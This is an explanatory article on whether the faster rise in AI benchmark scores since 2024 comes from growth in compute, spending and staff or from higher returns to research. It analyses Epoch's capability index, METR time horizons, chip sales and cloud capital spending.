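# Is AI Improving Faster Because of More Compute and Money, or Because Research Pays Off Better?

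## What counts as an input, and what counts as a return?

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, builds the strongest ones, and researchers track their progress with standard tests called benchmarks. Scores have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, found that its main index has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024. The companies' spending on chips, staff and data has grown very quickly too. The faster progress may come from larger inputs, a better return on each unit of input, or both. Economists ask the same question about countries, whose output can grow because people work more hours with more machines or because they use their time and machines better.

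Answering the question for AI requires deciding what counts as an input, and some of the most important factors could count as either inputs or returns.

### The inputs

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards success on practice tasks. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A released model's *training compute* is the total FLOP used in both stages.

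Experiments take far more computation than the final training run. Before a company commits to a design, it trains trial models, compares variants and discards most of them. The FLOP used in this work are the *research compute*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A company can therefore greatly expand its research while the training compute of its released models, the figure that outsiders usually try to estimate, barely changes.

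Researchers are another input, though a poorly measured one. Outsiders know the total headcount of some companies but not how many of those people do research. Data, which includes the text for pretraining and the worked examples and practice tasks for post-training, is even harder to measure. Companies now pay specialist suppliers large sums for it, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of what the leading companies spend.

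AI systems that write code and run experiments on their own now also supply *AI labour*, which uses compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. One way to measure inputs is to count AI labour alongside human staff. Another is to count only people and experiments, so that the same work appears as higher productivity among human researchers. The choice of method therefore changes whether the same progress is attributed to more inputs or to better returns.

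Companies' total spending combines all of these inputs in a single measure, but a dollar buys a different bundle of them each year because the price of a FLOP falls quickly and salaries do not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index that would correct for this.

### Two measures of output

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend. Early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum, and Epoch AI puts the time before a benchmark saturates at one to three years. A *capability index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The main one here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the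 expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 percent on it. If the slope is 1, a model one unit higher should score 73 percent, and a model two units higher 88 percent. Ho and colleagues let a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which in their case meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models took several of the same tests, two models that have no test in common still land on one scale.

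The zero point and unit of that scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A single score also leaves out differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that this may lead it to overrate some models.

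The *time horizon* expresses capability as a length of time. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent itself may need much less time, or more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the horizon grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a constant number of points per year and a constant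 doubling time describe much the same progress.

### A straight line from exponential inputs

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, by another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over several years that is an explosive curve, whereas the index has climbed in a line, or in two lines with a bend between them. The two patterns are compatible because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues write the relation as

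C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the number of points that each step in the logarithm adds, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Multiplying compute by four adds the same number of points whether the starting point is small or enormous. A company that wants the same gain every year must therefore multiply its compute every year, and a company that merely adds the same number of chips each year will see its gains shrink.

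The evidence for this relation comes from model families in which a developer used one recipe to train several sizes. Whitfill and colleagues compared the time horizons of models in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. After they allowed for the families' different starting levels, one common slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened a little at the high end of compute. Two families is a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive.

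Cunningham and colleagues take k, the number of ECI points gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, to be about 6.5. Doubling compute then adds about 4.5 points, and quadrupling it adds about 9. This k is probably too high because it comes from comparing different models. Later models had better methods as well as more compute, so some of the gains from methods may be attributed to compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring k only within three Llama families. Their average, converted to the ECI scale using the two reference models, is about 4.

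### Software progress and effective compute

The term b in that equation rises over time, because researchers find better ways to train. *Software progress* is the improvement in methods and data that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. Researchers measure it by the compute that it saves. If a model that needed 10 units of training compute last year needs only 2 this year, software efficiency has risen fivefold. Multiplying the two gives the quantity that drives the index:

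effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company that trains with 4 units of compute and is three times as efficient as it was a year earlier gets the result that would have taken 12 units with the old methods.

Many papers call gains in software efficiency "algorithmic progress". In a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers that name something of a misnomer, since much of the gain probably comes from better data rather than new algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and an analyst who measures only compute will mistake the results of that spending for a free improvement in software efficiency. Estimates of the rate of improvement are very uncertain. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

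Another weakness of the formula is its assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that scales up can therefore save a larger proportion of its compute with a method it already has. Anyone who fits the formula to such a company will credit software with gains that came only from the growth in compute. Ho warns against relying too heavily on these experiments, because they ran at scales far below those of real models and the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

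### Steady growth and acceleration

*Acceleration* means a rise in the rate of improvement. On the index, a straight line shows no acceleration, however steep it is. For the time horizon, a constant doubling time shows no acceleration, so *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) took the logarithm of the horizon before looking for a change in slope. Plotted in plain hours, the horizon would curve upwards even if the doubling time stayed constant. The index could have a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI intends a step from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as a step from 140 to 150, but that depends on the statistical model, and a different model might stretch one end of the scale and bend the line.

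To see what growth in inputs can explain, suppose a company quadruples its training compute every year, its software efficiency triples every year, and k is 6.5.

| Case | Training compute, yearly | Software efficiency, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Index points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 16.2 |
| Faster growth of compute | ×8 | ×3 | ×24 | 20.7 |
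| Faster software progress | ×4 | ×6 | ×24 | 20.7 |

If the company starts with 1 unit of compute, it adds 3 units in the first year, 12 in the second and 48 in the third. Each addition is four times the last, and each raises the index by the same 16.2 points. Record spending therefore doesn't explain a *faster* rise in the index, because the company was also setting spending records while the index rose at the old pace. For the yearly gain to increase, either the inputs must start to multiply faster or each unit must begin to yield more. The lower two rows of the table show these two cases. They produce the same index, so nobody can tell them apart without separate figures on compute.

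Under this rule, the company would also have to raise effective compute more than a hundredfold each year, instead of twelvefold, to make the yearly gain 90 percent bigger. If software efficiency kept tripling, training compute would have to grow about 37-fold a year. A higher k could also produce the bigger gain, for example if a FLOP of reinforcement learning added more points than a FLOP of pretraining, and this too would count as more progress per unit. Setting k to 4 shrinks all the gains in the table by almost 40 percent but does not change the comparison between the rows.

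Software efficiency improves through research, whose inputs include compute and staff. In the standard economic model of invention, which Whitfill and colleagues adopt, the rate of software progress depends on research effort and on how much researchers have already found, because the easy ideas tend to go first. Steady progress therefore requires research effort that keeps growing. Economists use the term "returns to research", or r, for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1 and research input triples every year, software efficiency also triples every year. The faster software progress in the bottom row of the table could therefore come from faster growth in research compute and staff. Only the part of the speed-up that faster input growth doesn't explain is a higher return.

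### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for the faster rise in capability since 2024. The first is *faster input growth*. Compute, staff or data may have begun to grow faster than before, while the same growth in inputs still produced the same gain in capability. The second is *higher returns to human research*. People may have found more productive ideas, so that the same growth in effort produced a larger gain. The candidate for such an idea is the training of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The third is *AI labour*. AI systems may have taken over enough of the research to speed it up.

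All of them came up within weeks over a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 and which scored well above the earlier trend. Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and withheld the details as sensitive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, adds a larger training run as another likely factor. Todd made a similar point about the results of early 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warning that one data point might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that no company could sustain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's safety policy uses this distinction in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate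 from before AI contributed much to research, and the plausible cause must be AI, not growth in compute or other inputs.

The three accounts differ most clearly on what would happen if spending grew more slowly. If faster input growth is the cause, progress slows in proportion after some delay, and returns to its old pace if spending growth recovers. Whitfill and colleagues worked out a strict version in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they estimate that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. Their calculation assumes that research compute alone limits software progress, so it excludes any speed-up from human or AI labour that does not need more chips.

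If human research now brings higher returns, progress would still slow, but it would stay faster than the same growth in spending used to deliver. In the example above, if training compute stopped growing, software progress at the old threefold rate would still bring about 7 points a year, and the sixfold rate would bring almost 12. Both figures would then decline, because the problems would keep getting harder while the research effort no longer grew. If the higher returns came from reasoning models, and these were a one-off discovery, progress would fall back as the gains from them ran out, even if spending kept growing as before.

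Of the inputs, AI labour depends least on outside money. A better model does more research on the same chips, which helps to produce a still better model, so progress might continue at the same pace or even speed up while budgets level off. How far this can go depends on the other inputs. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI currently speeds up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour needs compute for experiments, and software is only one of several sources of progress. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company with a fixed stock of chips gets little from more AI researchers, and the prediction moves back towards that of Whitfill and colleagues. METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain step,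 and does not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming.

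## How much faster have capability scores risen?

The 90 percent figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis that extends the Epoch Capabilities Index back to December 2021 and covers 149 models up to December 2025. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on release and fitted two straight lines to their scores, joined at a single point. It tested 5,000 possible dates for that point, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

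Seventeen scores are too few to estimate the size or date of a bend very precisely. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to randomly resampled data, the 90 percent interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The evidence that there is a bend at all is stronger. Two joined lines always fit at least as closely as one, so the analysts compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better on about 90 percent of the resampled datasets by one measure and about 80 percent by the other.

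The evidence for the slow period is weaker. Few benchmarks cover models from before 2023, and Epoch AI urges caution with those models' scores, although its conclusions change little without them. The size of the speedup also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, about seven points above GPT-3.5 from a year earlier. Claude 3 Opus set the next record almost a year later, by less than one point. Starting at GPT-4 therefore leaves out the seven-point gain and compares the later rise with a period of almost no improvement.

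Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with index data from 1 September 2026 and a different method, fitting separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, to June 2026. Sorting the models this way fixed the date of the change in advance, so September 2024 is not a second estimate of when the bend happened.

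### The time horizon

METR's time horizon also rose faster. Epoch AI applied its two-line method to the logarithm of the horizon and found a bend in October 2024, after which the logarithm rose 40 percent faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times on an old and a new set of tasks. The last column below converts the doubling times on the new set into growth per year.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth of the horizon per year, new tasks |
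|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | ×7 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | ×17 |

The rows cover overlapping periods, so 196 and 89 days are not the pace before and after a change. The trend since 2019 includes the fast recent gains, and the trend since 2024 starts from a low point. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and a November 2023 version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts just after this pause will look steeper than one that includes it.

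The choice of tasks also changes the result. METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend since 2023 steeper. The trends on the old and new tasks also rest on slightly different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. On the old tasks, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps heavily with the 162 to 223 days for the whole period since 2019. On the new tasks, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024.

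In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake had made the fitted success curves too shallow, which raised the estimates for strong models and lowered those for weak ones. The January doubling times are therefore slightly too short. But a 20 percent cut is only about a third of one doubling. The horizon doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025), so the speed-up since 2024 does not depend on the mistake.

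### A jump and a steeper slope

A smooth curve might describe faster progress as well as two straight lines do, and it would suggest a gradual cause. In an April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Barry tested eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each shape to the early data only, checked its predictions over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the procedure. This measured how well each shape predicted later scores rather than how closely it fitted past ones.

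Denain and Barry applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and two indexes they built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. They found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in the first three measures. Fitting separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models gave the best predictions, with a jump at the changeover and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so they do not claim to know the exact rate. They also checked, by filling in daily values between releases, that more frequent releases had not created the acceleration.

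A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best. On this benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting developers have not trained their models for. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a modest bend in the trend. Still, the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

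A jump in scores and a lasting steeper slope point to different causes. One discovery can produce a jump if companies adopt a method that gets more out of the same compute. Scores then rise once and, if nothing else changes, progress continues at its old rate. A slope that stays steeper needs a continuing cause, such as faster growth of inputs or a lasting rise in what each unit of input yields.

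Epoch AI's trend lines from September 2026 allow a rough division of the gain between an initial jump and a steeper slope. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the reasoning line stood at 162 points, while the old line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point difference and the steeper slope for the rest. The extension of the old line is hypothetical, since no one knows how non-reasoning models would have developed if companies had kept working on them as their main product.

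The method behind the April 2024 date fits two lines that must meet, so it cannot detect a jump. A sudden rise in September would appear as a steeper slope starting some months earlier, which may be why the method places the bend in April, before any reasoning model was on sale.

A discovery can also look like a steeper slope for a few years if companies need that long to exploit it fully. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that this is happening with the time horizon, and predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch AI's data that month with 162.5 points, half a point above the trend line.

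### The index has no natural unit

All these comparisons of speed assume that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes this, arguing that test scores can rank people without measuring how much better one is than another. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 100 to 110, but someone who gets six answers right on a mathematics test is not 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

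The distances between ECI scores depend on the index's S-shaped function, which treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark as equal to one from 73 to 88 percent. Other functions would rank the models in the same order but space them differently, and one that compressed the top of the scale enough would remove the bend in the trend.

The time horizon has the same problem, even though minutes are a real unit. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes, against 293 for Opus 4.5. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers implausible. He points out that each doubling of the horizon goes with a nearly constant rise, about six percentage points, in the share of METR's tasks that a model solves. The same results therefore look like steady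 progress when he plots the share and like explosive growth when he plots the minutes.

Lewis's more serious objection is that METR's measure and the ECI may both have started rising faster in the same year because the tests changed, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence of faster progress. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models excel. These newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. An index that increasingly consists of reasoning tests may overstate the general progress of reasoning models.

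METR's task set is similarly divided. Very short tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer ones. Models began to improve faster at about the time they had solved the short tasks. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models, steady progress would look faster from that point on. An experiment by METR fits this idea. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent success at a shorter task length. Lewis takes this as a sign that one curve cannot describe both kinds of task.

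Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive. Epoch AI's method gives each benchmark its own slope, so sharper tests alone would not necessarily bend the index. They would bend it if the benchmarks' curves also differ in shape, or if the mix of skills has shifted. WeirdML V2 shows no bend, which fits Lewis's explanation because that index uses a single benchmark throughout. It fits Epoch AI's explanation, that the benchmark has unusual rules, equally well.

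OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI, and the company's non-reasoning GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 two months later. A different choice of tests might put GPT-4.5 ahead, but no rescaling that preserves order can. Lewis also accepts that a different S-curve would mostly change the small gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad shape of the chart. The jump and the faster rise since 2024 are therefore better supported than the exact ratio of 1.85 between the slopes.

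Researchers can measure software efficiency without a unit of capability, because they only need to know when two models perform equally well to find out how much compute a new method saves. But showing that a company needs a tenth of the compute for the same result does not establish how much more capable its next model will be with ten times the compute.

### The periods that an explanation must match

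Estimates of when the 2024 speedup began range from April on the ECI to October on METR's horizon, and the first reasoning models appeared in September. If inputs explain the speedup, growth in compute, spending or staff must have sped up early enough to affect the models released from spring to autumn 2024. Epoch AI's interval allows a start as early as March 2023.

Progress may have sped up again in late 2025, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The ECI shows no second speed-up through June 2026. METR's tasks can no longer show whether one occurred, because none is longer than 30 hours and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to about seven hours when METR's public tasks are excluded.

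The main sign of faster progress comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast from Opus 4.5 onwards. Todd cites outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind most of the excitement, about on trend on Epoch AI's index. He suspects that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic (multi-step, autonomous) tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Any explanation of progress since late 2025 has to account for a speed-up that is visible at one company and on one index, but not yet across the field.

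## Did compute, spending and research staff grow faster after 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a boom in AI chips and data centres followed. Compute, spending and research staff can explain the faster rise in capability since 2024 only if they also grew faster. The table compares their yearly growth before and after the end of 2022. ×2 means that an input doubled within a year, and ×1.2 means that it grew by 20 percent.

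| Input | Growth per year before 2023 | Growth per year from 2023 | Did growth speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | ×4.5 (2020 to early 2023) | ×4 (early 2023 to mid-2025) | No |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | No estimate | ×6 in 2023, ×2.5 since 2024 | Probably in 2023, then slowed |
| Installed computing power | Probably below ×2.3 (Nvidia chips) | ×3 in 2025 (all makers) | Probably |
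| Capacity of the largest data centre | No separate estimate | ×3.3 (recent trend) | Unknown |
| Computing power per dollar of chips | ×1.4 (long-run trend) | ×1.5 | No, but uneven |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies | ×1.35 in 2021, ×1.2 in 2022 | ×1.0 in 2023, ×1.6 in 2024, ×1.7 in 2025, ×1.9 in 2026 (partly forecast) | Yes, from 2024 |
| US spending on AI compute | No estimate | ×2.4 in 2024 and in 2025 | Unknown; steady since 2023 |
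| US AI computing capacity | No estimate | ×3.1 in 2024 and in 2025 | Unknown; steady since 2023 |
| OpenAI's computing power | No estimate | ×3.7 in 2024, ×4.5 in 2025 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's compute spending | No estimate | ×2.4 in 2025, ×3.1 planned for 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's compute spending | No estimate | ×2.7 in 2025 | Unknown |
| Research staff at the laboratories | No estimate | No estimate | Unknown |

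Spending on data centres clearly grew faster after 2022, and the supply of chips probably did too. The compute used in the largest training runs did not grow faster over the period the estimates cover. The laboratories' own compute and staff affect research most directly, but figures for these either start too late to compare growth before and after 2022 or do not exist.

### The largest training runs

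Training compute has the longest record of any input. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models (widely cited, record-setting, historically important or heavily used ones) grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The best estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 was 4.4-fold a year, but the 90 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, so the data would also fit a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

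The models with the most compute matter more for record scores. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, compute growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the chips available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models caught up later. Their compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth among the ten largest fell to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3. The changes Epoch AI can date are therefore slowdowns, and they came years before capability began to rise faster.

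Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four- to sixfold. Three record-setting models allow a rough check for a change partway through, which a single six-year trend line could hide. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). The record grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

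The estimates are less reliable from early 2025 onwards because data on the training compute of closed models are limited, so an unusually large run in 2026 might not appear in the trend (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Companies also do not always increase training compute from one model to the next. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*).

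Still, by the earlier calculation, training compute alone could produce the speed-up only by growing about 37-fold a year. No estimate since 2022 comes close to that, so the missing data would have to show far faster growth for compute alone to be the explanation. Larger training runs can account for progress at the old pace, but they explain little of the speed-up in 2024 unless a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

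### Chips and clusters

Research compute comes out of a company's whole stock of chips, which can grow faster or slower than the compute used in a single training run. Analysts measure chips from different makers and generations in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023) with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

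The installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The pace before 2022 was probably slower, since that average includes part of the later boom. The H100's generation of chips made up 77 percent of the total when Epoch AI calculated it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The installed total kept growing quickly because recent chips make up most of it, and it tripled during 2025. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

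The timing of the 2023 surge fits the change in AI capability, which began to rise faster between spring and autumn 2024. A laboratory that received many more H100s in 2023 could run more experiments for the following year's models, though how long the extra chips take to affect models is uncertain. However, Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so they provide no baseline for normal annual growth before the boom.

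A large training run also needs many chips that work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) used public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that larger clusters were the main source of the growth in training compute. The biggest contained more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre known in late 2026, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Training compute has grown faster than cluster size because developers also trained for longer. A single trend cannot show whether clusters began to grow faster after 2022.

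### What a dollar buys

Spending and computing power can grow at quite different rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) tracks Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed on 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled only about every five years. Computing power per dollar therefore grew by roughly 40 percent a year.

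Chip performance per dollar has not grown faster since 2022. Epoch AI looked at the chips companies bought and found that it has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, with an interval of 36 to 66 percent. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is also close to 49 percent a year.

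Computing power per dollar rose unevenly, however. From 2023 to mid-2024, it grew only about 6 percent per year, because buyers were mostly still paying for H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to spending on AI chips of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and just under $200 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore grew about threefold in 2024 but only 1.6-fold in 2025. But a dollar bought 91 percent more computing power in 2025 than in 2024, after a gain of only 23 percent the year before. As a result, the computing power that buyers acquired grew nearly fourfold in 2024 and still roughly threefold in 2025.

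Even computing power only approximates useful work. These figures use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but a chip that has to wait for data from memory gains less than its peak speed suggests, and Nvidia's memory capacity and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. For running AI agents, the figures seem to understate growth instead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power, the basis of the H100-equivalent, grew only 2.6-fold.

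The largest independent laboratories rent most of their chips, so rental prices affect them more directly than purchase prices. Rents historically fell about 30 percent a year, but Todd notes that they rose 30 percent within four months in early 2026. At those higher rents, a laboratory could spend 30 percent more on compute without getting any more of it.

### Capital spending by the cloud companies

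The companies that rent out most of this computing power publish accounts, so their spending has the firmest data of any input. Their capital expenditure, or capex, covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capex at the largest cloud companies at $97 billion in 2020, $131 billion in 2021, $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. It then rose to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and Vanguard's figure for 2026, which includes analysts' forecasts, is $777 billion. Growth averages about 17 percent a year from 2020 to 2023 and about 72 percent a year from 2023 to 2026.

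Other counts show a similar recent pace. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew 70 percent a year. Epoch AI worked from the companies' filings because the companies' own totals differ in whether they include certain leases. Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) reports that the same companies, excluding Oracle, spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The pace may be hard to maintain, since Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

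Capital spending therefore grew much faster after 2022, but the timing makes it hard to explain the change in capability this way. Total spending did not rise in 2023. It rose strongly only in 2024, and a data centre that a company paid for that year could hardly have helped to train a model released that spring. Nvidia's AI sales, however, more than quadrupled in 2023, most likely because cloud companies shifted spending towards AI chips while their total stayed flat, and because newer buyers added to the demand.

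Capex also covers many things unrelated to building better models, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world total. Much of the rest went to recommending videos and advertisements or running other firms' models.

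### An estimate for the United States

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) what all AI computing in the United States would cost at rental prices, whoever owns the chips.

The estimates of spending and computing capacity start from projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. Combining these with each chip type's power draw and share of the installed stock gives the number of hours each type ran. Multiplying the hours by the chip's rental price gives spending, and multiplying them by its speed gives computing capacity.

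Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing by 145 and then 142 percent. Computing capacity grew faster, by 212 and then 214 percent, from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s to 10.7 million. This implies that a dollar bought about 30 percent more computing power each year. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so this gain comes entirely from the move to newer chips.

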